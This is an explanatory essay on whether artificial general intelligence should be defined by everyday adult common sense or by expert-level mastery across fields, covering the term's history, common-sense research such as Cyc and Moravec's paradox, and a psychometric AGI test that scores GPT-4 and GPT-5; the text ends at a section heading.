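# Should general intelligence be defined by everyday adult competence or by mastery of expert fields?

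## What the two definitions disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose intelligence is general, like a human's, rather than confined to one kind of task. The usual contrast is a chess program, which researchers call narrow AI because it may beat every living person at chess but cannot follow a recipe or a news story. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, illustrates the range of human intelligence with cooking, reading, arguing, mathematics and enjoying a film, all of which one person can do.

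Some people hold that a machine has general intelligence once it has the common sense and all-round competence of an ordinary adult (the everyday standard). Others hold that it must perform at a skilled or expert level across many specialised fields (the expert standard). A machine could meet either standard and fail the other, so a listener learns little from an announcement that AGI has arrived without a definition or a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made such announcements in September 2026 without specifying either.

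### Where the term came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted machines that could think about anything. That proved very hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to problems in single domains, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online history that Wang still updates. The label "narrow AI" came later, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked it up from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

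Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future wars. He used it for systems that rival or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence at almost any point in industrial or military operations. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. People train for years to do these jobs, so the first recorded definition leaned towards the expert standard, although it also required general knowledge.

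The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel writes that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the other options. Kurzweil's "strong AI" had two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the makers of a program as good as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" to mean AI that has a mind. The new phrase also echoed the general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel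 learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, in which the goal of building broadly capable machines seemed to have been lost. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term came into use, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those making no progress.

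*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Pennachin and Goertzel's book, lists chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as narrow. Except for driving, people get good at these through long study. Expert performance in one field was the model of what general intelligence was not. No single system performed like an expert in dozens of fields, so nobody had to decide how to classify one. Much of the present argument is about that case.

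### The two standards at their strongest

Defenders of the everyday standard take "general" to mean competence that isn't limited to fields marked out in advance. An adult with no special training can usually cope in an unfamiliar kitchen, between two quarrelling colleagues, or on the first day of a new job. They know that a full cup spills when it tips, that somebody who says "fine" may be furious, and that an instruction's wording may not capture its purpose. Nobody could list all such situations beforehand. On this view, expertise is an addition to general intelligence, not a requirement for it. Most adults have never argued a case in court or proved a theorem, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had a similar standard in mind in 1970 when he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.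 The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, also follows this standard by requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

Defenders of the expert standard compare a machine with everything that humans have learned to do, of which an ordinary adult can do only a small part. An ordinary adult cannot read a scan, design a bridge or audit a bank, and on this view a machine with the same limits would lack most of what makes human intelligence powerful. A machine that could do all of these would have a wider range than any individual has ever had, and it would seem odd to deny that it was general because it was bad at a physical task such as cooking. OpenAI's charter comes close to this standard by defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plenty of paid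 work needs no expertise, but a system could hardly meet this definition without mastering many trained occupations.

Both sides can call their standard "general" because they mean different kinds of breadth. The everyday standard covers the situations one person meets in a lifetime, while the expert standard covers the fields that a whole population divides among its members. Wang distinguishes four readings of the "G" in AGI: a system that can solve all problems (which no researcher has proposed as a goal), one that can solve all the problems humans can, one that can solve all computable problems, and one that can at least try any problem it can represent. The everyday and expert standards both belong with the second reading, since each is limited to problems that humans can solve.

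Both definitions measure intelligence against humans, which invites an objection. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition with humanity as its only yardstick should not be called "general", since human abilities are a small part of what intelligence could be. Pennachin and Goertzel had conceded long before that human intelligence is "not all that general", because so much of it serves the problems of our evolutionary past. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, partly because being good at one thing can make a mind worse at another. Young children's changeable minds help them learn fast and flexibly but also make them poor long-term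 planners.

Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general but maintains that some are more general than others. This seems right, but it leaves the dispute open, because someone still has to decide which limited range of abilities counts as general intelligence.

### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence refers to how well a system does things, which is separate from how broad its abilities are. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes an early definition from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1964 described a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely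 articulate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, discussed in *AI as IA* (2025), allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which is far beyond people in one area and useless outside it. The expert standard requires a machine to match specialists, which is less than Good's definition requires. But sources draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running tally, sets AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence at the level of an expert in practically any field, so a machine that only just met a broad expert standard would count there as superintelligent.

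Neither definition requires a machine to be conscious, in the sense of having any experience, because both judge it by what it can do. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be conscious. Some writers use "strong AI" to mean AGI and others use it to mean machines with experience, which has encouraged people to confuse the two. Pennachin and Goertzel added to the confusion by describing the goal of AGI as a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings".

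### Five choices in every definition

Short definitions of AGI leave a lot unspecified. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and asks which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI* by writing the definition out mathematically. Anyone who calls a system an AGI must specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, time and outside help the system may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined rather than false. Five choices account for most of the difference between the everyday and expert standards.

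One disagreement is over which people the machine should be compared with. Majumdar complains that "human level" does not identify any particular group, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and available tools. Even a more careful phrase can leave the group unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a definition, common in expert surveys, of systems able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". If the typical human is a member of the public, the bar for surgery is very low, but if it is a typical surgeon, the definition comes close to the expert standard.

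Which tasks to include is a separate decision, and the range has narrowed over time. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car. Mitchell recalls that common definitions of AGI shrank to cognitive tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That change alone removes much of everyday life from the test but almost nothing from law or mathematics.

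Choosing specialists as the comparison group still leaves open how well a machine must perform. A definition could require it to equal the median specialist, to beat nine in ten of them, or to reach a fixed score.

The combination rule turns many results into one verdict. Majumdar gives two such rules. The first is the average score over the tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. The second sets a tolerance for failure, δ, and reports the highest score the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks. With δ at 10%, for instance, a system earns a score of 80% only if it gets 80% or more on nine tasks in ten. The average lets excellent results on some tasks make up for very poor results on others, while the tolerance rule limits how far they can.

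Finally, a definition may measure what a system can do now or how well it can learn. Wang and Goertzel wrote in a 2007 chapter, which Wang quotes, that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but has the potential to solve any of them given the right experience. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Aguilera Briones compares Chollet's measure with Google DeepMind's graded levels of performance and a definition based on a "well-educated adult", and concludes that the three measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

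The everyday and expert standards differ mainly in their comparison group and range of tasks. Two people who both favour the everyday standard can disagree just as sharply about the other three choices.

### Two invented systems

Suppose a test covers four everyday abilities and four expert fields, with a pass mark of 80%. The everyday abilities are following a conversation among several people, planning a week's meals on a budget, finding the way round an unfamiliar building, and noticing that an instruction makes no sense. The expert fields are law, medicine, physics and accountancy. System A scores 90% on each everyday ability and 30% in each expert field. System B scores 50% on each everyday ability and 95% in each expert field.

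| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday abilities only | 90%, passes | 50%, fails |
| Expert fields only | 30%, fails | 95%, passes |
| Average of all eight | 60%, fails | 72.5%, fails |
| Worst of all eight | 30%, fails | 50%, fails |

A passes only the everyday standard, and B passes only the expert standard. If all eight scores have equal weight, B has the higher average and could be called the more general of the two. A moves ahead if the everyday abilities together carry more than about 62% of the weight, on the ground that people use them far more often. A's average reaches the pass mark only if those abilities carry at least five-sixths of the weight, and B's only if they carry a third or less, so both fail at any weight in between.

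The level required to pass matters as much. If the pass mark drops to 50%, B passes on every row of the table, while A still fails in the expert fields. Majumdar's tolerance rule, which sets how many tasks a system may fall short on, can also reverse a verdict. If the limit is half the tasks, A scores 90% and B scores 95%, and both pass comfortably. If it is a quarter, A drops to 30% and B to 50%.

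Which system does better depends on the comparison group, even when the systems' scores stay the same. If a typical adult would score 85% on the everyday abilities and 10% in the expert fields, A beats the typical adult on all eight, including law and physics, where its own scores are low, while B loses on four. If the comparison is instead with specialists who would each score 90% in their own field, B beats the lawyer at law and the physicist at physics, and A scores far below both. But those specialists are four different people, and the physicist would presumably do about as badly at law as anyone else, so no single person would pass the expert half of the test. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that makes it an unfair test of general intelligence or a suitably demanding one.

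Finally, suppose both systems study for a month. A's score in the expert fields rises to 85%, while B's everyday scores stay the same. Someone who measures present performance would say A became the more general system only after that month, but someone who measures the ability to learn would say it was more general all along, even when it scored 30% in medicine.

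## Common sense and the case for making it the standard

Ordinary adults rely all day on knowledge that nobody taught them as a subject. In a 1959 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would reason with such knowledge. He said that a program has common sense if it works out for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. The definition sets no minimum amount of knowledge.

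### The airport problem

McCarthy's example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program starts with five facts in logical notation: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county). It also has a few general rules. "At" carries over, so if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. A person can walk between any two points in a walkable place, and can drive between any two points in a drivable place once he has reached his car. Home counts as walkable and the county as drivable. The reasoning then goes like this:

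1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so the man can walk from the desk to the car.
2. Walking there would put him at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so from the car he can drive to the airport.
4. Walking and then driving would put him at the airport, which is what he wants.
5. The program concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)), or "walk to the car".

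McCarthy chose the problem because almost anyone could solve it and no program yet could. He left out any ready-made statement that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with 1,000 known places contains nearly half a million pairs of places. Nobody remembers a separate fact about each pair, so he thought giving the machine such a fact would be cheating.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, said that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, that the man might cancel his flight, and that any sensible plan depends on when the plane leaves, which the example leaves out. His main objection was that even a machine with millions of facts in memory would need some way to pick out the few relevant to its problem. McCarthy replied that he had simplified the example to study the kinds of reasoning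 it required, and that researchers could easily add complexity once they had solved the conceptual problems at this scale. Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth on that last point, since picking out the relevant facts remained a problem for logical programs for decades.

### What later writers put under the term

*Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, a paper on recognising what people do in videos, quotes two later definitions. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat defined common sense as what an encyclopedia's writers would assume their readers already knew, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Marvin Minsky used the term for things that we expect other people to know. Unlike McCarthy's definition, both refer to what people assume others know.

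Most lists of what common sense includes are similar. The examples below come from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), an account of Lenat's attempt to write down common sense.

| Part of common sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Everyday physics | Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. |
| Other minds | If the police arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence", it was the police who were afraid. |
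| Time and plans | Nobody can remember an event that has not happened yet. |
| Social norms | A driver need not make eye contact during a conversation. |
| Relevance | Someone asking for a flight's destination may mean today's diverted plane or the usual route, and may want the name of a city or a runway. |

Relevance differs from the rest because it is more a way of choosing among facts than a body of facts. It became central to McCarthy's view. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, wrote that human-level AI requires programs that can deal with the "common sense informatic situation", by which he meant the position people are normally in, with incomplete information and no way to tell beforehand which facts will matter. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, contrasted this with "bounded" situations, where somebody has already decided what to take into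 account. Chess is bounded because nothing outside the rules and the position can affect whether a move is legal or wins.

### Why it proved hard to build

In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat said that around 1983 he saw almost every branch of AI stalling for the same reason, which was that programs had no common sense. He thought a machine could not learn common sense by reading, since reading already requires it. To tell which meaning of "pen" fits "the box is in the pen", a reader must know something about the sizes of boxes and pens. So in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter about a million everyday truths by hand. The system was then supposed to learn the rest by itself.

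By 1995 his team had put in about a hundred person-years of work and reached a million statements. Nearly every statement had exceptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats each statement as true by default and files it under contexts that state their assumptions, such as that everyone present is healthy and the light is good. When statements conflict, it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. The team had tried giving each statement a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up the numbers, so they switched to recording that one statement was more likely than another.

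Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s. The project went on for decades, took some 2,000 person-years and grew to about 30 million statements, but the take-off he had predicted did not happen. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed to other researchers. Cyc is therefore an imperfect test of whether people can write common sense down, since few outsiders could examine or improve it. Lenat never gave up on the approach. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining Cyc with language models because Cyc can show every step of its reasoning. They considered the language models' answers plausible but not reliably correct.

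In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that typing facts into a machine, however many, could not give it common sense, because everyday understanding is mostly know-how and not a stock of unwritten facts. For example, people stand closer to a friend than to a stranger when they talk, and closer still in a noisy room, but hardly anyone could state the rule. A machine given such a rule would need more rules to apply words like "friend" and "noisy", and others to apply the new rules. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they never start from bare facts. They are already in a situation, with bodies and things they care about, so some features stand out before they begin to reason. He and his brother Stuart also argued that beginners at a skill follow explicit rules, while experts mostly just see what to do.

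This is a strong argument against Cyc's method but a weaker one against machine learning, because nobody writes out a neural network's knowledge as facts. Dreyfus recognised the difference but still doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise as people do. The computer scientist Peter Denning defends a related view in a 2026 book, *Turing's Error*. According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Will Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Remain Out of Reach?* (2026), Denning holds that human intelligence depends on bodily, social and cultural knowledge that a computer cannot fully represent. Blizovsky notes that this is a thesis, not an experimental finding. If it is true, machines without bodies should keep failing at some everyday tasks however much text they are trained on.

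The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed the difficulty to evolution. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls how laboratories connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed, and did much worse than a six-month-old baby. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox.

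Moravec's reason was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, which is why large parts of the brain do both extremely efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought people are bad at it but hadn't noticed because they had no competition. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina alone, and ten trillion to match the whole brain. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and the common-sense knowledge that goes with them.

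*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes this claim, which was about how much computation each ability takes, from the looser claim that people now call Moravec's paradox, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for machines, and the reverse. Little evidence supports the looser claim. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, which leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until machines suddenly became good at it around 2012.

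Some mismatches are real, however. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, language models mostly did best on the tasks where human experts agreed about the answers, but did badly on one group of tasks that the experts found obvious. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) attributes such failures to missing "core knowledge", the basic understanding of the world that human development builds on.

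The paradox helps explain why people underrate what an ordinary adult can do, but it does not show that everyday tasks are the right standard. If a task counted as a mark of general intelligence just because it was hard for machines, the standard would change every time engineers solved one.

### Arguments for the everyday standard

Most adults have general intelligence without being experts in anything, so expertise can't be a requirement for it. This argument refutes the claim that a machine must match specialists, but it doesn't show that a machine must have everyday competence, because there may be more than one way to be general.

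Besides common sense, adults have the ability to learn, and most could learn a trade if they had to. A machine that coped well with daily life but could never learn bookkeeping would match what an adult does now but lack much of what makes adults a convincing example of general intelligence. A definition based on ordinary adults should probably require the ability to learn as well.

Another argument is that expert work itself depends on everyday judgement that no textbook mentions. Moravec complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no knowledge of what people, diseases or bicycles were. In 1984 McCarthy made a similar criticism of MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for infections. If told that a patient had cholera, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient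 would probably die long before the course ended. Any adult who knew what cholera does would see that something more urgent was needed.

The argument that expertise requires common sense is good for fields such as medicine and law, where almost anything about a client's life can matter. It fails for closed fields like chess, which machines mastered without everyday judgement. Even in medicine, the argument can be used to support the expert standard. If nobody can practise medicine well without common sense, a demanding enough medical test will detect the lack of it, and a separate everyday test adds nothing. Supporters of the everyday standard have to show with evidence that a machine can pass the expert tests and still lack common sense, because thinking about what expertise involves can't settle the question.

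Defenders of the everyday standard also say that unplanned situations test flexibility better than set problems do. An exam question is what McCarthy calls a bounded situation, and the examiner has already done part of the work by deciding what is relevant. When a parent smells smoke while the phone is ringing and a toddler is in the bath, the situation is not bounded, and the parent has to decide what is relevant.

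This argument seems right as a criticism of exams, but it favours everyday tasks less than it appears to. Expert work also brings surprises, such as when surgeons find unexpected bleeding or trial lawyers hear witnesses change their stories, and much of daily life is routine. The argument therefore supports testing machines on unplanned situations in both expert work and everyday life. Such tests are hard to mark, because the judges have to agree on what a sensible person would have done in circumstances that none of them foresaw.

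### Whether common sense is a body of facts that people share

Lenat described Cyc as an expert system whose field is everyday objects and actions. That description is a problem for the everyday standard. If common sense is a large collection of learned facts, it differs from other fields of knowledge only in that most people have learned it. A machine could then learn it the way it learns law, and there would be no particular reason to call the result general.

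The best reply goes back to Bar-Hillel's question about relevance. Someone may know that cups spill and that guests dislike wet trousers, but to move the cup before the guest sits down, they must also notice that these facts are relevant when nobody has asked about cups. On this view, a list of true statements, however long, is only the material for common sense. If that is right, many tests of common sense are inadequate, because they measure knowledge of the statements rather than what a person or machine would do unprompted.

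It is also unclear whose facts count as common sense. People often define common sense as what all sensible people know, but *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, by CSSLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that this is circular, since we recognise sensible people by their common sense. In 2024, two of the group's members, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, tried to avoid this problem by measuring agreement instead. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each person 50 statements drawn at random from a set of 4,407. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

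Ruomeng Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, explains that a statement's "commonsensicality" is √(*ac*), where *c* is consensus and *a* is awareness. Consensus is 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of people who agree with the statement, so it is 0 when opinion splits evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. A statement needs both consensus and awareness to score well.

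*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) includes ratings for individual statements. Of the people who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed with it, and everyone who saw it expected most others to agree. That gives it a consensus of 0.78, an awareness of 1 and a score of about 0.88. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus is 0.14, so even if everyone had guessed the majority view, its score would have been at most 0.38.

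Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, and abstract statements about people and society scored lower. *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press account of the study, reports that about 44% of the statements were rated commonsensical by at least three-quarters of respondents, and only 6.6% by all of them. Age, education and politics made little difference to a person's own score. Whiting told Penn Today that social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others are thinking, was associated with a higher score.

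Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs groups of different sizes share. On a sample of 50 statements, only about 8% of people gave matching answers on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half. Liu explains that these figures rely partly on a statistical model's predictions of how people would have answered statements they never saw. The model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true figures may be even lower.

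These numbers overstate the problem for the everyday standard. About 38% of the statements came from news articles, political campaign emails and popular sayings, where writers often appeal to common sense to persuade people, so the set doesn't represent what adults need to know to get through a day. The group measure is also very strict, because members have to match on every statement. If 90% of people agreed on each of 12 unrelated statements, only 28% would agree on all 12. The study gives little reason to doubt that people share an understanding of everyday physics. It raises more doubt about the social part of common sense, where a test's author may be marking machines against personal opinions.

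One way around the problem is to score only how well someone knows what other people believe, regardless of whether they agree. A person can think a custom silly and still know that everyone else at the table expects it, and for most purposes that knowledge is what matters. An everyday standard could test machines for the same knowledge.

A standard based on common sense would still have to say whose common sense it means. Whiting and Watts used statements in English and left other cultures for later research. A 2001 study by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues suggests how cultures might differ. They tested children in a Kenyan village on the herbal medicines that local families used for common illnesses. The children who knew most about the herbs tended to do worse on tests of school vocabulary. Children in that village learned, as part of growing up, what a European would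 call specialist botany.

What an ordinary adult can do also changes over time. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren who now pass calculus have done something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, without necessarily being more intelligent than their ancestors. Even within a single population, Nguyen and colleagues found such large differences between people that they reject the idea of one level of "human performance" and instead report what share of people a given model beats. This solution is workable, though it requires replacing "as good as an ordinary adult" with something like "better than half the adults in this population", which is less natural but more precise.

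### What "adult" adds

Most of the examples in this debate are things an eight-year-old knows. Cups spill, hidden toys still exist, and a friend who has been left out will be upset. Yet few parents would leave an eight-year-old in charge of a baby for the weekend. Minsky listed babysitting among the things no machine could yet do. It tests adult competence better than questions about such facts, because a babysitter has to notice problems early, tell a serious cry from a tired one, and know when to ring the parents.

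Psychologists have studied this sort of judgement under the name of practical intelligence. *Testing Common Sense*, a 1995 paper by Sternberg and colleagues, focused on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience, usually without being taught and often without being able to put it into words. A typical test describes a problem at work, such as a new manager with too many tasks and an impatient boss, and asks people to rate possible responses. The closer their ratings are to those of people who are successful in that job, the better they score. Sternberg's group found that scores tended to rise with experience, had little to do with IQ, and predicted job performance moderately well. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the evidence came from a few small and unusual samples, and did not show a general practical ability separate from the intelligence that IQ tests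 measure.

In a 1987 study, Steven Cornelius and Avshalom Caspi gave adults aged 20 to 78 a set of everyday problems with shopping, housework, family, friends and colleagues, along with a test in which they completed series of letters. Older people did better on the everyday problems and worse on the letters. If that pattern is general, a standard of everyday adult competence includes skill gained from years of experience, as well as the abilities of a mature brain.

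Everyday competence can be seen as a kind of expertise, which blurs the line between the two standards. Sternberg's tests measure what distinguishes experienced managers from new ones, and that is a form of expertise. Dreyfus thought people master walking across a crowded room in much the same way as they master chess. Moravec called all of us "prodigious olympians" in perception and movement, whose abilities go unnoticed because everyone has them. On this view, an ordinary adult is an expert in ordinary life, and the two standards would differ in how many people share a skill rather than in how much skill a task takes.

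Defenders of the everyday standard can accept this and argue that widely shared skills matter more because every other human activity depends on them. But they can no longer present their standard as the less demanding one, since it may be harder to meet than the requirements for a medical degree.

### Coffee in a strange kitchen

The coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home, requires nearly every part of common sense. The machine has to find the kitchen without wandering into the bedrooms, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, guess that the filters are in a cupboard nearby, and work the lid without breaking it. If there is no coffee, it should ask, or offer tea. No one could write out the steps in advance for every house.

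Making coffee also requires hands, and people disagree about whether a test of intelligence should require them. Somebody who is completely paralysed cannot make coffee, yet nobody doubts that person's general intelligence. Including physical tasks also makes the result depend on the machine's body, so a robot may fail because its gripper is too weak.

Those who want to keep physical tasks can answer that a paralysed adult still understands kitchens and could talk a visitor through making coffee. This suggests a version of the test in which the machine watches through a camera and directs a person who does exactly what it says. If the person succeeds, the machine has shown that it can work out how to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, even when the filters are missing, without having to control a body.

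Dreyfus would not have been satisfied with that, because the person holding the jug would supply the know-how in dispute, such as how hard to push a stiff lid and when to stop pouring, without anyone noticing. A machine that passes only the test without hands has an adult's knowledge of kitchens but not an adult's skill in them. Whether that is enough depends on whether "all-round competence" means knowing how a task should go or being able to do it. The phrase "an ordinary adult" doesn't settle which, because adults can usually do both.

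## Turning the adult standard into a test

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave out the physical part of the coffee test because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of a robot's gripper. Their test has no physical tasks beyond moving a pointer on a screen. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult, and a long appendix sets out what a machine must do to qualify. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the theory of intelligence that the test follows.

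### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century, and they use factor analysis to look for patterns in the scores. Suppose people with large vocabularies usually also know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. Then vocabulary and history probably draw on one ability, and rotating shapes on another.

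The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges the results of many such studies in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which things were paired or scanning a page for a symbol. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, such as visual processing or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the top layer is the general factor. Since the late 1990s, the makers of nearly all the major IQ tests that a psychologist gives in person have followed the theory, openly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence, though they also cite psychologists who dispute it.

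A clear advantage of using a theory about people is that AI researchers did not pick the abilities, so the list doesn't just reflect the contrasts between humans and machines that interest them. But factor analysis works only on differences between people. Every healthy adult knows that a bottle dropped on concrete will probably break, so a question about it can't distinguish one adult from another, and test-makers have no reason to include it. The psychologists' list may therefore leave out abilities that all adults share, even important ones. This is a problem for the everyday standard, which is largely about such abilities. The paper makes up for some of this by adding questions from AI benchmarks.

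### Ten abilities at 10% each

The authors derive ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score. Equal weights reward breadth and reflect the authors' uncertainty about which human abilities matter most in a machine. A total of 100% means AGI. The table gives one sample task for each ability and the scores, out of 10%, for two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
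|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper picking up a can of crisps knows they are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
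| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Notice that an aeroplane in a picture has lost a wing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two piano notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser, one at a time | 3% | 3% |
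| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into smaller parts with their own weights and pass marks. Finding the rule behind a pattern, for example, is worth 4%. The test for it uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about finding the missing piece in a grid of shapes. The machine attempts the puzzles as pictures and again as descriptions in words, for up to 2% each. For each version, it scores 0% if it does worse than the median person, 1% between the median and the 90th percentile, and 2% at the 90th percentile or above.

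The memory tests begin with something new, such as a phone number, a short story or a stranger's face. The questions come in a separate session, after two days' or a week's worth of other experiences. Both models scored zero on all nine parts. A language model gets its lasting knowledge from training. After that, it can use new information only while that information is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and the window is empty at the start of a new session.

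GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It earned 21 of the 50 points for reasoning, working memory, memory storage, vision and hearing, compared with 2 for GPT-4. The two models scored the same on retrieving memories and on speed. Both could list ideas quickly, but they also made things up. A machine asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should reply that he never fought one. To get full marks for accuracy, a model must have an error rate below 5% on a quiz of short factual questions, without looking anything up.

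Hendrycks and colleagues graded the models themselves and expect that others might arrive at different totals. The project's website lists only these two models, so the 57% score is for a system from 2025. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed how a 2026 model would do, but did not score it. He expected GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it work as an agent, to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

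Scoring newer systems requires deciding what counts as remembering. Many agents write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session, and such an agent could easily produce a phone number from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in the memory tests. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength, such as a very large context window, to cover for a missing ability. A strict grader would give the note-taking agent none of the 10% for storage, while a lenient one might give it most of that. People keep diaries too, which supports the lenient grader, but someone who could remember nothing without a diary would have a serious impairment.

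### The 2% for common sense

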